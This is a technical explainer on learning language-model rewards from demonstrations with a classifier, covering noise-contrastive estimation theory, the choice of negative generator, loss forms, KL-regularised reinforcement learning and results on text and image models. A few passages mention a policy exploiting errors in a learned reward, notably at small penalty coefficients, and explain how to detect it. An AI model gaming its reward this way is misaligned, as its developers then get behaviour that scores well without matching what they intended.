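# Choosing negative generators for reward learning from demonstrations: what noise-contrastive estimation theory says

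## Background: turning demonstrations into a reward with a classifier

Reward learning from demonstrations means building a function that scores behaviour, using only examples of good behaviour. For a language model, each demonstration is a prompt x paired with a response y written by an expert (a person or a stronger model). The responses to x are samples from the demonstration distribution p_demo(y|x). We have no formula for this distribution, only the collected demonstrations. A reward is a function r(x, y) that gives each response a number, higher for better. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to produce responses with higher rewards.

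Developers ordinarily use demonstrations without a reward. They take a base model (here, a language model before any training on the demonstrations) and train it further to predict each token, or word piece, of the expert responses from the tokens before it. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the result is the fine-tuned model. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) identifies SFT with what robotics researchers call behaviour cloning, and with that method's well-known fault, which is that the model is trained only to continue the expert's text but has to continue its own text in use.

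A reward scores whole responses, including those the model itself has written. A developer can use it to run reinforcement learning or to keep the highest-scoring of N sampled responses (best-of-N). Most rewards for language models are learned from preference labels, for which annotators mark the better of two responses. Sun and van der Schaar argue for alternatives because these labels are noisy and expensive, turning them into scores requires modelling assumptions, and private data cannot always be shared with annotators. Demonstrations often exist already, for instance as prescriptions in medical records. On a helpfulness task with a two-billion-parameter model, best-of-N under a reward learned without preference labels beat the plain fine-tuned model in 93% of comparisons. That figure may be too high, since GPT-4 judged the comparisons and had also written the demonstrations. The reward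 came from a variant of the classifier described below, with samples from the fine-tuned model in place of the demonstrations.

### What a perfect classifier computes

Learning a reward from demonstrations requires other responses to compare them with. A second language model, the negative generator q(y|x), produces these responses, called negatives, by answering the same prompts. Let ν (the Greek letter nu) be the noise-to-data ratio, the number of negatives per demonstration. The developer labels demonstrations 1 and negatives 0, and trains a classifier, the discriminator D(x, y), to output the probability that response y to prompt x is a demonstration. The logistic loss is −log D for a demonstration and −log(1 − D) for a negative, with natural logarithms throughout.

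To find the best possible discriminator, take one prompt and let the number of examples grow without limit. The loss per demonstration becomes a sum over all possible responses:

L = − Σ_y [ p_demo(y|x) log D(x, y) + ν q(y|x) log(1 − D(x, y)) ]

A discriminator of unlimited capacity can set its output for each response independently of the others, so one can minimise the sum term by term. Write p and q for the two probabilities of some particular response. The derivative of its term with respect to D is −p/D + νq/(1 − D). This is zero when p(1 − D) = νqD, that is, when

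D = p / (p + νq)

The second derivative, p/D² + νq/(1 − D)², is positive everywhere, so the term has this one minimum. Dividing D by 1 − D gives p/(νq), and taking the logarithm gives the logit, the number a neural classifier computes just before it squashes its output into a probability:

log D − log(1 − D) = log p_demo(y|x) − log q(y|x) − log ν

The first two terms on the right are the log density ratio. It is positive for responses the expert would give more often than the negative generator, and negative for the rest.

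Martino (2026), in *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling*, derives the same optimum from Bayes' rule, without calculus. The prior odds that a response is a demonstration are 1 to ν, and observing the response multiplies those odds by p/q. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022), in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, state the same optimum, but their printed formula omits a logarithm, so it applies the sigmoid to the ratio itself.

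The constant log ν shifts the logit of every response to every prompt by the same amount, so it doesn't change rankings or differences. If a response is equally likely under q and p_demo, its log density ratio is zero. With one negative per demonstration, D is 0.5 and the logit is 0. With nine, D is 0.1 and the logit is −log 9, or −2.20, even though the response is the same. Anyone who needs the absolute level can add 2.20 back. The relevant ν is the ratio of negatives to demonstrations in the loss, so a developer who collects nine negatives per demonstration but trains on balanced batches has ν = 1.

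The derivation assumes unlimited data, a network that can represent any function, and an optimiser that finds the minimum. It also assumes that the demonstrations and negatives cover the same mix of prompts. Otherwise, the logit would also include the log ratio of the prompt frequencies. Here q is the distribution the developer actually sampled the negatives from, including any temperature or truncation, and it may differ a good deal from the probabilities the model assigns by default.

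### Noise-contrastive estimation

The theory of this classifier comes from work on a different problem, fitting unnormalised models of data. Gutmann and Hyvärinen addressed it in *Noise-contrastive estimation* (2010) and at full length in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012). An unnormalised model assigns every point a positive number, but the numbers do not add up to one, and the constant needed to normalise them (the partition function) often takes too much computation to find. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, cannot treat this constant as one more parameter, because the likelihood then rises without limit as the model's scale increases.

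Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) gets round this with a classifier. The statistician picks a noise distribution p_n whose density is available as a formula and draws ν noise points for every data point. The model is

log p_m(u; θ) = log p⁰_m(u; α) + c

where p⁰_m is the unnormalised part with parameters α, c is the free scaling constant, and θ stands for both together. The classifier is then p_m / (p_m + ν p_n). This is the optimal discriminator from above with the model in the place of the unknown data density, and training it means adjusting α and c. Inflating c no longer pays. It does raise the classifier's confidence that the data points are data, but it also raises its confidence that the noise points are data, and the loss on those goes up.

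Gutmann and Hyvärinen proved that, with unlimited data and a free choice of function, the objective has a single maximum, where log p_m equals the log density of the data, provided the noise covers every region where data occur. At this maximum p_m integrates to one, even though they imposed no normalisation constraint. For models with finitely many parameters, they proved that the estimate converges to the true values as the sample grows. They illustrated this on a five-dimensional Gaussian whose normaliser they treated as unknown, using standard normal noise to estimate the fifteen distinct entries of its precision matrix and c as a sixteenth parameter.

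Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, carried the method over to whole passages of text, with a language model as the noise. Their model of human text is a fixed, pretrained language model P_LM corrected by a trainable score E, the energy:

P(y|x) ∝ P_LM(y|x) exp(−E(x, y))

Normalising P_LM times exp(−E) directly would mean summing over every possible continuation, which is about 10¹⁸⁸ terms for a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and continuations of 40 tokens. But P_LM is both part of the model and the noise distribution, so it cancels inside the classifier and leaves a logit of −E. Fitting the model therefore means training a network to tell human text from machine text. In the ideal limit, P_LM times exp(−E) equals the distribution of human text. In practice, the corrected model predicted held-out books and news better than the language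 models that Deng and colleagues compared it with, and human raters preferred its output.

Deng and colleagues use the same classifier as the reward recipe, trained to distinguish demonstrations from samples of a language model. The two uses differ only after training. Deng and colleagues multiply P_LM by the learned ratio to obtain a distribution, whereas a reward designer keeps −E and discards P_LM.

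### A fixed target and a moving one

Without the known noise density, NCE becomes density-ratio estimation, a statistical problem with its own literature. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) describes the problem as learning the ratio directly from two sets of samples, without estimating either density, and treats classification as one of several techniques. *Your copula is a classifier in disguise* (2024) gives two conditions for the classifier version: q must be non-zero wherever p is, and the two classes must have equal prior odds, though the second condition can be relaxed. This approach doesn't require a formula for q. NCE does, because it also recovers the data density. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) describes this step as extracting the ratio from the optimal classifier and multiplying it by the known noise density. *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning*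 (2023) explains that NCE replaces the data density in the ratio with the model's density, so that training the classifier fits the model.

The difference matters when q changes. Suppose an expert gives a certain response with probability 0.02, while one negative generator gives it with probability 0.01 and another with probability 0.04. The log density ratio is log 2, or +0.69, against the first generator and −0.69 against the second, so switching generators changes the response from rewarded to penalised. In NCE, the statistician adds log q back and gets log 0.02 = −3.91 with either generator. The choice of noise distribution in NCE therefore affects only how precisely one estimates the quantity, whereas in reward learning it also changes the quantity being estimated.

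The learned reward depends on the negative generator, which limits how much one can borrow from NCE theory. NCE's theorems on the choice of noise compare ways of estimating the same target, so they cannot rank two negative generators that lead to different rewards. This dependence also qualifies a common argument for learning rewards, that a reward is the most concise and portable description of a task. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) repeats this argument as the intuition behind the field. A log density ratio is less portable than the argument suggests, because one of its two densities is the negative generator's.

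The classifier's logit estimates the log ratio log(p_demo(y|x)/q(y|x)). If the negatives come from an open model, a developer can use either this ratio or log p_demo(y|x) as the reward, because the model's token probabilities give log q(y|x) for any response. Adding log q(y|x) to the logit gives an estimate of log p_demo(y|x), and the choice of q then affects only the error in that estimate. If the negatives come from a commercial model that returns text without probabilities, only the ratio is available. Which of the two is the better reward depends on the policy (the model under training) and on the penalty that keeps it near its starting point.

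A third, better-known arrangement of the same parts is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator network learns to produce samples that a classifier misclassifies as data. *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* (Goodfellow, 2014) compares GANs with NCE. Both use the same classification objective, but in NCE the noise is fixed and the classifier contains the learned density, while in a GAN the classifier is an unrestricted network and the generator learns the distribution. Reward learning with a fixed negative generator combines the GAN's unrestricted classifier with NCE's fixed noise. Adversarial imitation learning, the older tradition of learning from demonstrations in robotics and control, is closer to a GAN. It repeatedly retrains the classifier on the policy's latest behaviour, so q, and with it the reward, changes throughout training.

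### Binary and pairwise losses

NCE as first stated concerns a single distribution with a single normaliser. A language model faces a separate distribution, with its own normaliser, for every prompt. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, worked out what follows from this for two losses. The binary loss is the logistic loss above. The ranking loss takes a demonstration together with K negatives for the same prompt and maximises the softmax probability of picking out the demonstration by its score. With K = 1 this is

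log σ( r(x, y_demo) − r(x, y_neg) )

where σ is the sigmoid. It is the Bradley-Terry loss, the pairwise loss that developers use to fit rewards to human preferences. Here no human has compared the two responses, and the demonstration wins by definition.

The pairwise loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Add 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and the loss does not change. Ma and Collins proved that this is the only freedom left: two scoring functions that the ranking loss cannot tell apart differ by some c(x), a constant for each prompt. The ideal pairwise reward is therefore the log density ratio plus an arbitrary c(x). The binary loss leaves no such slack. At its optimum, and after one has added log ν back, the exponential of the logit averages exactly 1 over the negatives for each prompt, because the sum of q times p/q is the sum of p. A score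 of zero then has the same meaning on every prompt, namely equal probability under expert and negative generator. (Their proofs use one noise distribution for all prompts, but the argument about the constant works prompt by prompt and so carries over to a q that depends on x.)

The binary loss requires a scoring function flexible enough to set the right overall level of scores on every prompt. If the function is too inflexible, the errors spread to comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Ma and Collins give an example with two equally common prompts, two possible responses, and a model with only two free parameters. The first parameter covers response 1 to prompt 1, and the second covers the other three combinations, whose true probabilities are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2. The model can represent the true distribution when its scores are normalised separately for each prompt, and the ranking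 loss recovers it. With noise that picks each response half the time, the binary loss sets the first parameter to 1/4, which is correct, and the second to 7/12, the average of the three probabilities it covers. It therefore estimates the odds between responses 1 and 2 on prompt 1 as 3 to 7 instead of 1 to 3, and more data or more negatives would not correct this.

In simulations with a simple linear scoring function that lacked a term for each prompt, Ma and Collins found that the binary loss did worse than the ranking loss. It missed the true distribution, and its error grew with the number of prompts. The binary loss did better when they trained neural networks to predict the next word of newspaper text. With 1,600 negatives per example, their smallest network reached a test perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 104.8 with the binary loss and 110.6 with the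 ranking loss. Adding a term that pushed the normalisers towards a constant lowered the ranking loss's perplexity to 105.4. They think these networks were flexible enough to absorb the normaliser without a separate term for each prompt. A reward model that starts from a large language model and takes the whole prompt as input should have more than enough capacity to do the same, though scoring complete responses is a fairly different task from predicting the next word.

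For many purposes the free constant c(x) does no harm. Best-of-N compares responses to one prompt, so c(x) drops out. It also drops out of the optimal policy in KL-regularised reinforcement learning, where the model maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. But c(x) matters when a developer compares scores across prompts. Keeping every response above a fixed threshold, or looking for the prompts on which the model does worst, means selecting partly by an arbitrary number. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation over a batch of mixed prompts, a common training practice, is also affected. Variation in c(x) inflates the standard deviation, which shrinks the reward differences between responses that the model should learn from. Given these uses, the binary loss is the better default, and the pairwise loss is the fallback when the scoring function isn't flexible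 enough to fit the right constant for each prompt.

### Three rewards from one classifier

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) divides adversarial imitation learning into estimating the density ratio and assigning a reward to it, and notes that researchers have given the second step much less attention. Three reward assignments are in common use: the logit of D, log D, and −log(1 − D). Their names vary between papers, so the formulas are a safer way to identify them. Ghasemipour and colleagues use "GAIL", for generative adversarial imitation learning, to mean log D, while Chirra and colleagues use it for −log(1 − D) and call log D the "GAIL-heuristic". Both call the logit "AIRL".

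For a perfect discriminator and ν = 1, the three rewards take these values:

| p_demo / q | logit | log D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | −6.91 | −6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1/10 | −2.30 | −2.40 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 2.30 | −0.10 | 2.40 |
| 1000 | 6.91 | −0.001 | 6.91 |

Only the logit equals the log density ratio over the whole range. log D follows it closely for responses that are much likelier under the negative generator q than under the expert, then flattens out towards zero. The logit rises by 4.61 but log D by only 0.09 between a response that is ten times likelier under the expert than under q and one that is a thousand times likelier. −log(1 − D) is flat near zero where the ratio is low and follows the logit closely where it is high, and the two rewards add up to the logit. If most of a weak policy's responses are far likelier under q than under the expert,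 −log(1 − D) gives them all a reward close to zero, so the policy gets little indication of which ones are less bad. log D clearly separates those responses but hardly separates good responses from excellent ones.

The constants that were harmless in the logit matter again in the two curved rewards. Log D equals −log(1 + νq/p) and −log(1 − D) equals log(1 + p/(νq)), so each curve bends where p/q equals ν. If a response is equally likely under q and the expert, its log D reward is −2.30 with nine negatives per demonstration, compared with −0.69 with one, and the gaps between its reward and those of other responses also change. Passing a pairwise-trained score through a sigmoid and taking log D is worse, because the free constant c(x) puts the bend in a different, arbitrary place for every prompt.

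In control tasks, the logit is not always the best reward. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) found that the logit worked best when the demonstrations came from a trained policy, but −log(1 − D) worked better when they came from people. Chirra and colleagues used a language model in an evolutionary search for new reward functions, and the best one they found outperformed the standard ones on simulated robots and simple video games. All of these experiments retrain the discriminator as the policy improves, so they test which reward keeps training stable while both are changing. A fixed negative generator removes that concern, which strengthens the case for a reward whose meaning one can state.

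A well-known objection to the curved rewards is less of a concern for text. The objection is that their signs are fixed, since −log(1 − D) is always positive and log D is always negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes how agents given a positive reward at every step may loop to keep collecting it and never finish the task. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) adds that a reward that is never positive cannot express a bonus for staying alive. Both problems come from adding up rewards over episodes of varying length. A language model usually gets one reward, at the end of the response, so adding a constant to it favours neither long nor short responses, but scoring every token would bring the problem back.

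Sun and van der Schaar use the logit, read directly from the network. This also avoids a numerical problem: in single-precision arithmetic, D rounds to exactly 1 once the logit passes about 17, so a logit recomputed from D would be infinite. In exact arithmetic, all three rewards give the same best-of-N selection because each increases with the density ratio. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between rewards, and only the logit keeps these equal to differences in log density ratio.

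## Matching the negative generator to the policy the reward will train

A log density ratio compares the expert with the negative generator, q. Reinforcement learning starts from a second model, the reference policy π_ref, and the KL penalty pulls the trained policy towards it. A reward that suits one reference policy can move another well past the demonstrations or barely change it.

### The policy that maximises a penalised reward

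In KL-regularised reinforcement learning, the developer maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence of the policy π from the reference policy. This divergence is the average of log π − log π_ref over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For a single prompt (so x can be left out), the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

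Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), both sums fit under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The denominator does not add up to one over all responses. Call its sum Z, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = −β KL(π || π*) + β log Z

The last term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so π* is the only policy that maximises J. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the objective in this form, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same policy with a Lagrange multiplier. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies the formula for π* with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and notes that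 Ziebart derived it in 2010 for reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. Training multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

Now let the reward be a perfect logit, r = log(p_demo/q). The optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) [ p_demo(y) / q(y) ]^(1/β)

At β = 1, the optimal policy π* is proportional to p_demo × π_ref/q. It therefore equals p_demo only if π_ref/q is constant over every response an expert might give. Drawing the negatives from the reference policy ensures this, because q then equals π_ref and the two cancel.

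In the matched case Z is also 1, so J(π) is −KL(π || p_demo). J starts at minus the divergence between the reference policy and the expert, and rises towards zero during training. With a perfect reward J can't be positive, so a positive value larger than sampling noise means the policy is exploiting errors in the reward. Interpreting J this way requires the binary loss, with log ν added back, because a pairwise loss leaves an unknown constant for each prompt. Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the policy's responses can differ from the expert's, as *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) points out for image models. If J is within 0.02 nats of zero, the share of the policy's responses with any given property, such as being correct, is within √(0.02/2) = 0.10 of the expert's share.

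Tilting cannot raise the probability of a response above zero if the reference policy gives it zero probability. Language models rarely give exactly zero, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small. Training never samples such a response, so in practice the policy does not learn to produce it, however high its reward.

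The formula also shows that the two curved rewards, unlike the logit, do not lead to the demonstration distribution. With matched negatives and β = 1, the reward −log(1 − D) gives exp(r) = 1 + p_demo/(νq), so the optimal policy is a mixture of one part p_demo to ν parts q. With nine negatives per demonstration, a perfectly trained policy would still draw nine in ten responses from the reference policy. Under the same conditions with ν = 1, the reward log D gives an optimum proportional to p_demo·q/(p_demo + q), which favours responses that are likely under both p_demo and q.

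### Four kinds of response

Suppose every response to a prompt falls into one of four types. The fine-tuned model (SFT) has learned the expert's formatting but still makes more mistakes than the expert, while the base model rarely formats its answers well. The last two columns give the logit of a perfect discriminator.

| Response type | p_demo | Base | SFT | Reward, base negatives | Reward, SFT negatives |
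|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, well formatted | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.60 | +2.77 | +0.29 |
| Wrong, well formatted | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | +0.69 | −1.10 |
| Correct, badly formatted | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.08 | −1.61 | 0 |
| Other | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 | 0 |

The two rewards disagree even about the sign for a wrong, well-formatted answer. Combining each reward with each starting point, at β = 1, produces these policies:

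| Response type | Base negatives, base start | SFT negatives, SFT start | Base negatives, SFT start | SFT negatives, base start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, well formatted | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.940 | 0.068 |
| Wrong, well formatted | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.059 | 0.017 |
| Correct, badly formatted | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.407 |
| Other | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.508 |

Both matched pairs recover p_demo. They do so with very different rewards, so neither set of negatives is the right one in itself.

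When the negatives come from the base model but reinforcement learning starts from the SFT model, the policy overshoots. The reward reflects the full difference between the base model and the expert, and fine-tuning has already covered most of it, so reinforcement learning applies much of the change a second time. If fine-tuning had reproduced p_demo perfectly, no further training would be needed, yet this reward would still raise the probability of correct, well-formatted answers from 0.80 to 0.98.

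The overshoot raises the share of correct, well-formatted answers from the expert's 80% to 94%, which a developer might welcome. But it does so by amplifying every difference between the expert and the base model, whether or not the difference matters. The expert gives wrong, well-formatted answers 1.25 times as often as correct, badly formatted ones. That ratio is 3.75 for the fine-tuned model and rises to 37.5 after training on the reward. When the trained policy falls short of the ideal answer, it therefore tends to get the format right and the content wrong.

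Using SFT negatives when training starts from the base model has the opposite fault. The fine-tuned model formats its answers as often as the expert does, so the reward favours good formatting only as far as it correlates with correctness. But the base model still has a lot to learn about formatting. The share of correct, well-formatted answers therefore rises only from 0.050 to 0.068, even though the reward is a perfect density ratio and the optimisation is exact.

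### What the penalty coefficient changes

With matched negatives and any β, the optimal policy satisfies

log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + (1/β) [ log p_demo(y) − log π_ref(y) ] + constant

So 1/β acts as a step length along the line from the reference policy to the expert, measured in log-probability. At β = 1 the step ends on the demonstration distribution. At β = 2 it stops halfway, and at β = 0.5 it goes on for the same distance again. The share of correct, well-formatted answers in the example changes as follows:

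| Matched pair | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base negatives, base start | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| SFT negatives, SFT start | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The SFT pair is less sensitive to β because its whole line is shorter.

As β goes to zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the reference policy supports, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that these responses may exploit errors in the reward. If the logit for a response is too high by 0.5, the policy gives that response about 1.6 times the odds it should have at β = 1, but about 150 times (e⁵) at β = 0.1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies rewards that are either 0 or 1 and argues that when the network cannot represent π* exactly, a small β also drives training towards narrow policies that score well but lose most of the reference policy's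 variety. The argument rests on the same KL identity, so it probably applies to log density ratios too.

Only the scale of the reward relative to the penalty matters. A developer who needs another β for stable training can multiply the logit by β to keep the optimum at p_demo. This scaling is easy to forget. Language-model training runs often use a β of a few hundredths, chosen for rewards on other scales, and at β = 0.04 an unscaled logit gives a step length of 25.

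Some algorithms also rescale the reward. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) describes how group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, s. If the KL penalty is a separate term, this division is roughly equivalent to replacing β with sβ. At the start of training in the example, s is about 1.5 for the base pair and 0.6 for the SFT pair, so a nominal β of 1 is too cautious for the base pair and too aggressive for the SFT pair. The value of s also drifts as the policy changes, and differs from prompt to prompt. Anyone who wants the matched result should switch this division off.

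### Repairing a mismatch

Sometimes the negatives already exist and come from the wrong model. If the developer can compute q's probabilities, the repair takes one line:

corrected reward = logit + log q(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

For a perfect logit, this equals log p_demo − log π_ref, the reward that matched negatives would have given. For example, with base negatives, a correct, well-formatted answer gets a reward of +2.77. If training starts from the fine-tuned model, adding log 0.05 and subtracting log 0.60 gives +0.29, the value in the SFT column.

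Penalising KL divergence from q achieves the same thing. The KL penalty normally uses the model where training starts, but it need not. At β = 1, the plain logit minus KL(π || q) has its maximum at π = p_demo, whichever model training starts from. This version also requires log q for every response the policy samples.

In reward learning, the idea of building log q into the classifier comes from Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*. When the generator's density is known, they argue, the discriminator need not learn it, and they use

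D(τ) = exp(−c(τ))/Z / [ exp(−c(τ))/Z + q(τ) ]

where τ is a trajectory (for text, a whole response), c is a learned cost and Z a learned constant. In code, this means subtracting log q from the input to the final sigmoid. This is the classifier of noise-contrastive estimation with the generator as the noise, so the ideal cost does not depend on where the negatives came from. Finn and colleagues proved that training it alongside the generator is equivalent to an existing method of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a cost function from an expert's behaviour.

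Their paper was purely theoretical. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, implemented the proposal for simulated control tasks and found that it learned very poorly, which they attributed to the high variance of estimates over whole trajectories. They switched to a discriminator that judges one action at a time. For text, where each action is a token, the simplest version of their discriminator learns, at the optimum, the log-probability of the expert's next token. Supervised fine-tuning already estimates that quantity, so this fix gives a developer working with text nothing new.

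All these corrections are sensitive to small errors on long text because log q(y|x) is a sum over tokens. Suppose the log-probabilities from the scoring software differ from those of the generating software by 0.01 nats per token, always in the same direction. Over 1,000 tokens that comes to 10 nats, more than the 6 nats separating the best and worst responses in the example. The error also grows with length, so it favors either long responses or short ones. Errors are larger if log q ignores the sampling settings. If truncation removed unlikely tokens, many of the policy's responses have a q of zero and no finite correction.

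A second problem remains even when every probability is exact. Consider a 1,000-token answer that is e²⁰⁰ times likelier under the expert than under the base model, and e¹⁹⁰ times likelier under the fine-tuned model than under the base model. If the negatives come from the base model and reinforcement learning starts from the fine-tuned model, the discriminator's logit should be 200 and the corrected reward 200 − 190 = 10. But at a logit of 15 the loss on a demonstration is already about 0.0000003, so training nearly stops there and the corrected reward comes out as 15 − 190 = −175. An answer typical of the base model has the opposite error and gets a large positive reward. The correction term outweighs the learned one, and reinforcement learning moves the fine-tuned model back towards the base model.

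The same ceiling on the logit distorts a matched reward much less. The developer adds nothing to a matched reward's logit, and the penalty log π − log π_ref, though also a sum over tokens, starts at zero and grows only as the policy moves away from π_ref. For short answers, or when q and π_ref are close, adding log q back is a sound correction that takes little compute. Otherwise it is safer to sample new negatives from the reference policy and retrain the discriminator, which requires one round of generation and one of classifier training.

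### What a matched reward adds to fine-tuning

If learning a reward and training a policy on it can at best recover the demonstration distribution, a developer could fairly ask why supervised fine-tuning is not enough. Fine-tuning minimises KL(p_demo || π), whose minimum is also at π = p_demo, so with unlimited data and capacity the two methods produce the same policy.

Fine-tuning and matched reinforcement learning differ when the model cannot represent p_demo exactly. Fine-tuning heavily penalises the model for finding any demonstration unlikely, so a limited model spreads its probability to cover every demonstration and puts some of it on responses no expert would give. Matched reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(π || p_demo), which penalises the policy for responses the expert would rarely give. Finn and colleagues give this as the main reason to use adversarial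 training even when a model's density is available, since the samples look more realistic, though they are less diverse. They add that a network that scores responses flexibly is usually easier to build than one that generates them equally flexibly.

Whether this helps is an empirical matter, and two projects with matched negatives provide evidence.

### Matched negatives in text and images

In the residual energy-based models of Deng and colleagues, the negative generator matches the reference policy by construction, because the language model being corrected also generated the negatives. Their model is the tilting formula with q = π_ref and β = 1, though they did no reinforcement learning. To generate a passage, they drew 10,000 continuations from the language model and picked one at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. With enough draws, this samples from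 the tilted distribution. Best-of-N instead takes the highest-scoring draw, so it overshoots the tilted distribution as N grows. In the four-type example, with base negatives and draws from the base model, best-of-31 matches the expert's 80% rate of correct, well-formatted answers, while best-of-100 reaches 99%.

Their models were tiny by current standards, so the results are dated. On news articles, a 12-layer language model with 203 million parameters had a test perplexity of 17.57, which the best correction lowered to about 14.0. For a 24-layer model of the same size, the correction lowered perplexity from 14.89 to about 12.1. On books, it lowered the 12-layer model's perplexity from 18.29 to about 15.3. The corrected figures are estimates because the normalising constant requires sampling, but they agreed closely with exact values at the last token, where it was feasible to enumerate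 every possibility.

Extra parameters do not explain the gain. A single conventional model with 408 million parameters reached 15.74 on the news articles, and a correction network that read text only from left to right reached 15.6 at about the same total size. A correction network that read in both directions reached 14.6 with fewer parameters and no extra training data. A discriminator can use the end of a passage to judge its beginning, which a model that writes one token at a time cannot do. This is probably the strongest reason to expect a learned reward to add something to fine-tuning on text.

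Beltran-Velez and colleagues carried out the full procedure, reinforcement learning included, for image generators. They call it Discriminator-Guided RL. They start from the tilting formula, require its optimum at β = 1 to be the data distribution, and read off the ideal reward as the log ratio of the data density to the base model's density. They then train a discriminator once, on real images against the base model's samples, and use its logit as a fixed reward for the same base model. (They write λ for 1/β.)

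Their discriminator does not see the images directly. A frozen, pretrained encoder φ, normally the vision model DINOv2, turns each image into a list of features, and the discriminator is a linear function of these. The reward can therefore only correct differences that the encoder registers, and the target is no longer the full data distribution. Beltran-Velez and colleagues proved that, with a perfect discriminator on those features, the new target solves

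minimise KL(p || p_base) subject to p having the same distribution of features as the data

The proof splits the KL divergence into two parts. The first compares how often the two distributions produce each set of features, and the constraint fixes it. The second compares how they divide probability among images with the same features, and it is zero when p keeps the base model's proportions.

In the four-type example, suppose the encoder captures formatting but not correctness. The expert formats 90% of answers well and the base model 10%, so with base negatives the reward multiplies the probability of every well-formatted answer by 9 and divides that of every badly formatted one by 9. A policy that starts from the base model then matches the expert's 90% exactly, but its well-formatted answers are half right and half wrong, 0.45 each, because the base model's were split evenly too. Correct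 answers overall rise only from 45% to 49%, compared with 88% for the expert. A reward model made of a small trained layer on top of a frozen language model is restricted in the same way, so the designer's choice of features determines which parts of the expert's behaviour the policy can learn.

The improvements for images were large. For SiT, one of four generators tested, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) fell from 9.38 to 2.62 at β = 1. FID compares the mean and covariance of features from generated and real images, and lower is better. It uses a different encoder from the reward, so the improvement does not come only from optimising the metric itself. Measured in DINOv2 features, the distance for the same model fell from 242 to 96.

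These figures are for sampling without classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that exaggerates the influence of the requested image class. With the best guidance settings for each, the original SiT had an FID of 1.50 and the retrained one 2.43, so guidance alone did better on this measure. In other feature spaces, the retrained models mostly stayed ahead, but by less. β = 1 was also not the best setting. The distance in DINOv2 features was lowest for β between 0.1 and 0.2, variety fell at 0.05, and by 0.025 the models had collapsed onto the images the discriminator scored highest. The runs at these lower values also used a penalty that smooths the discriminator. Smoothing tends to shrink the logits, and a smaller β would compensate, which may explain part of the gap between theory and practice. β = 1 is therefore a principled starting point for tuning.

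The choice of features mattered more than classification accuracy. A discriminator trained from scratch on the images reached 95% accuracy on held-out data but gave the worst reward of those compared.

Beltran-Velez and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training could have achieved the same result. They generated about 52 million images from a model trained with their method, then trained a fresh copy of the base model on them with its original objective. The copy improved quickly but levelled off well short of the model that generated the images, despite training on more than 150 times as many samples as reinforcement learning had used. For these models, then, more data did not make up for the difference in objective. The result may not carry over to language models, because image generators of this kind train on a regression loss rather than on likelihood.

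### Negatives from the current policy

To keep the negative generator matched to the policy throughout training, the developer can draw negatives from the current policy, so that q = π at every step. A perfect logit is then log p_demo − log π, and its average over the policy's own responses is −KL(π || p_demo). Finn and colleagues derived the same objective for the generator in their scheme. Maximising it minimises the reverse KL without a separate penalty, but only if the reward is updated as the policy changes. If the developer froze the discriminator and kept training without a penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on whichever response had the highest p_demo/π when the discriminator was frozen. The final discriminator also can't be reused as a reward, because, as Fu and colleagues note, it outputs 0.5 for everything once the policy matches the expert. Adding the usual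 penalty towards a fixed reference policy keeps the policy from fully matching the expert. With coefficient β, the optimum is the same as for a frozen, matched reward with coefficient 1 + β.

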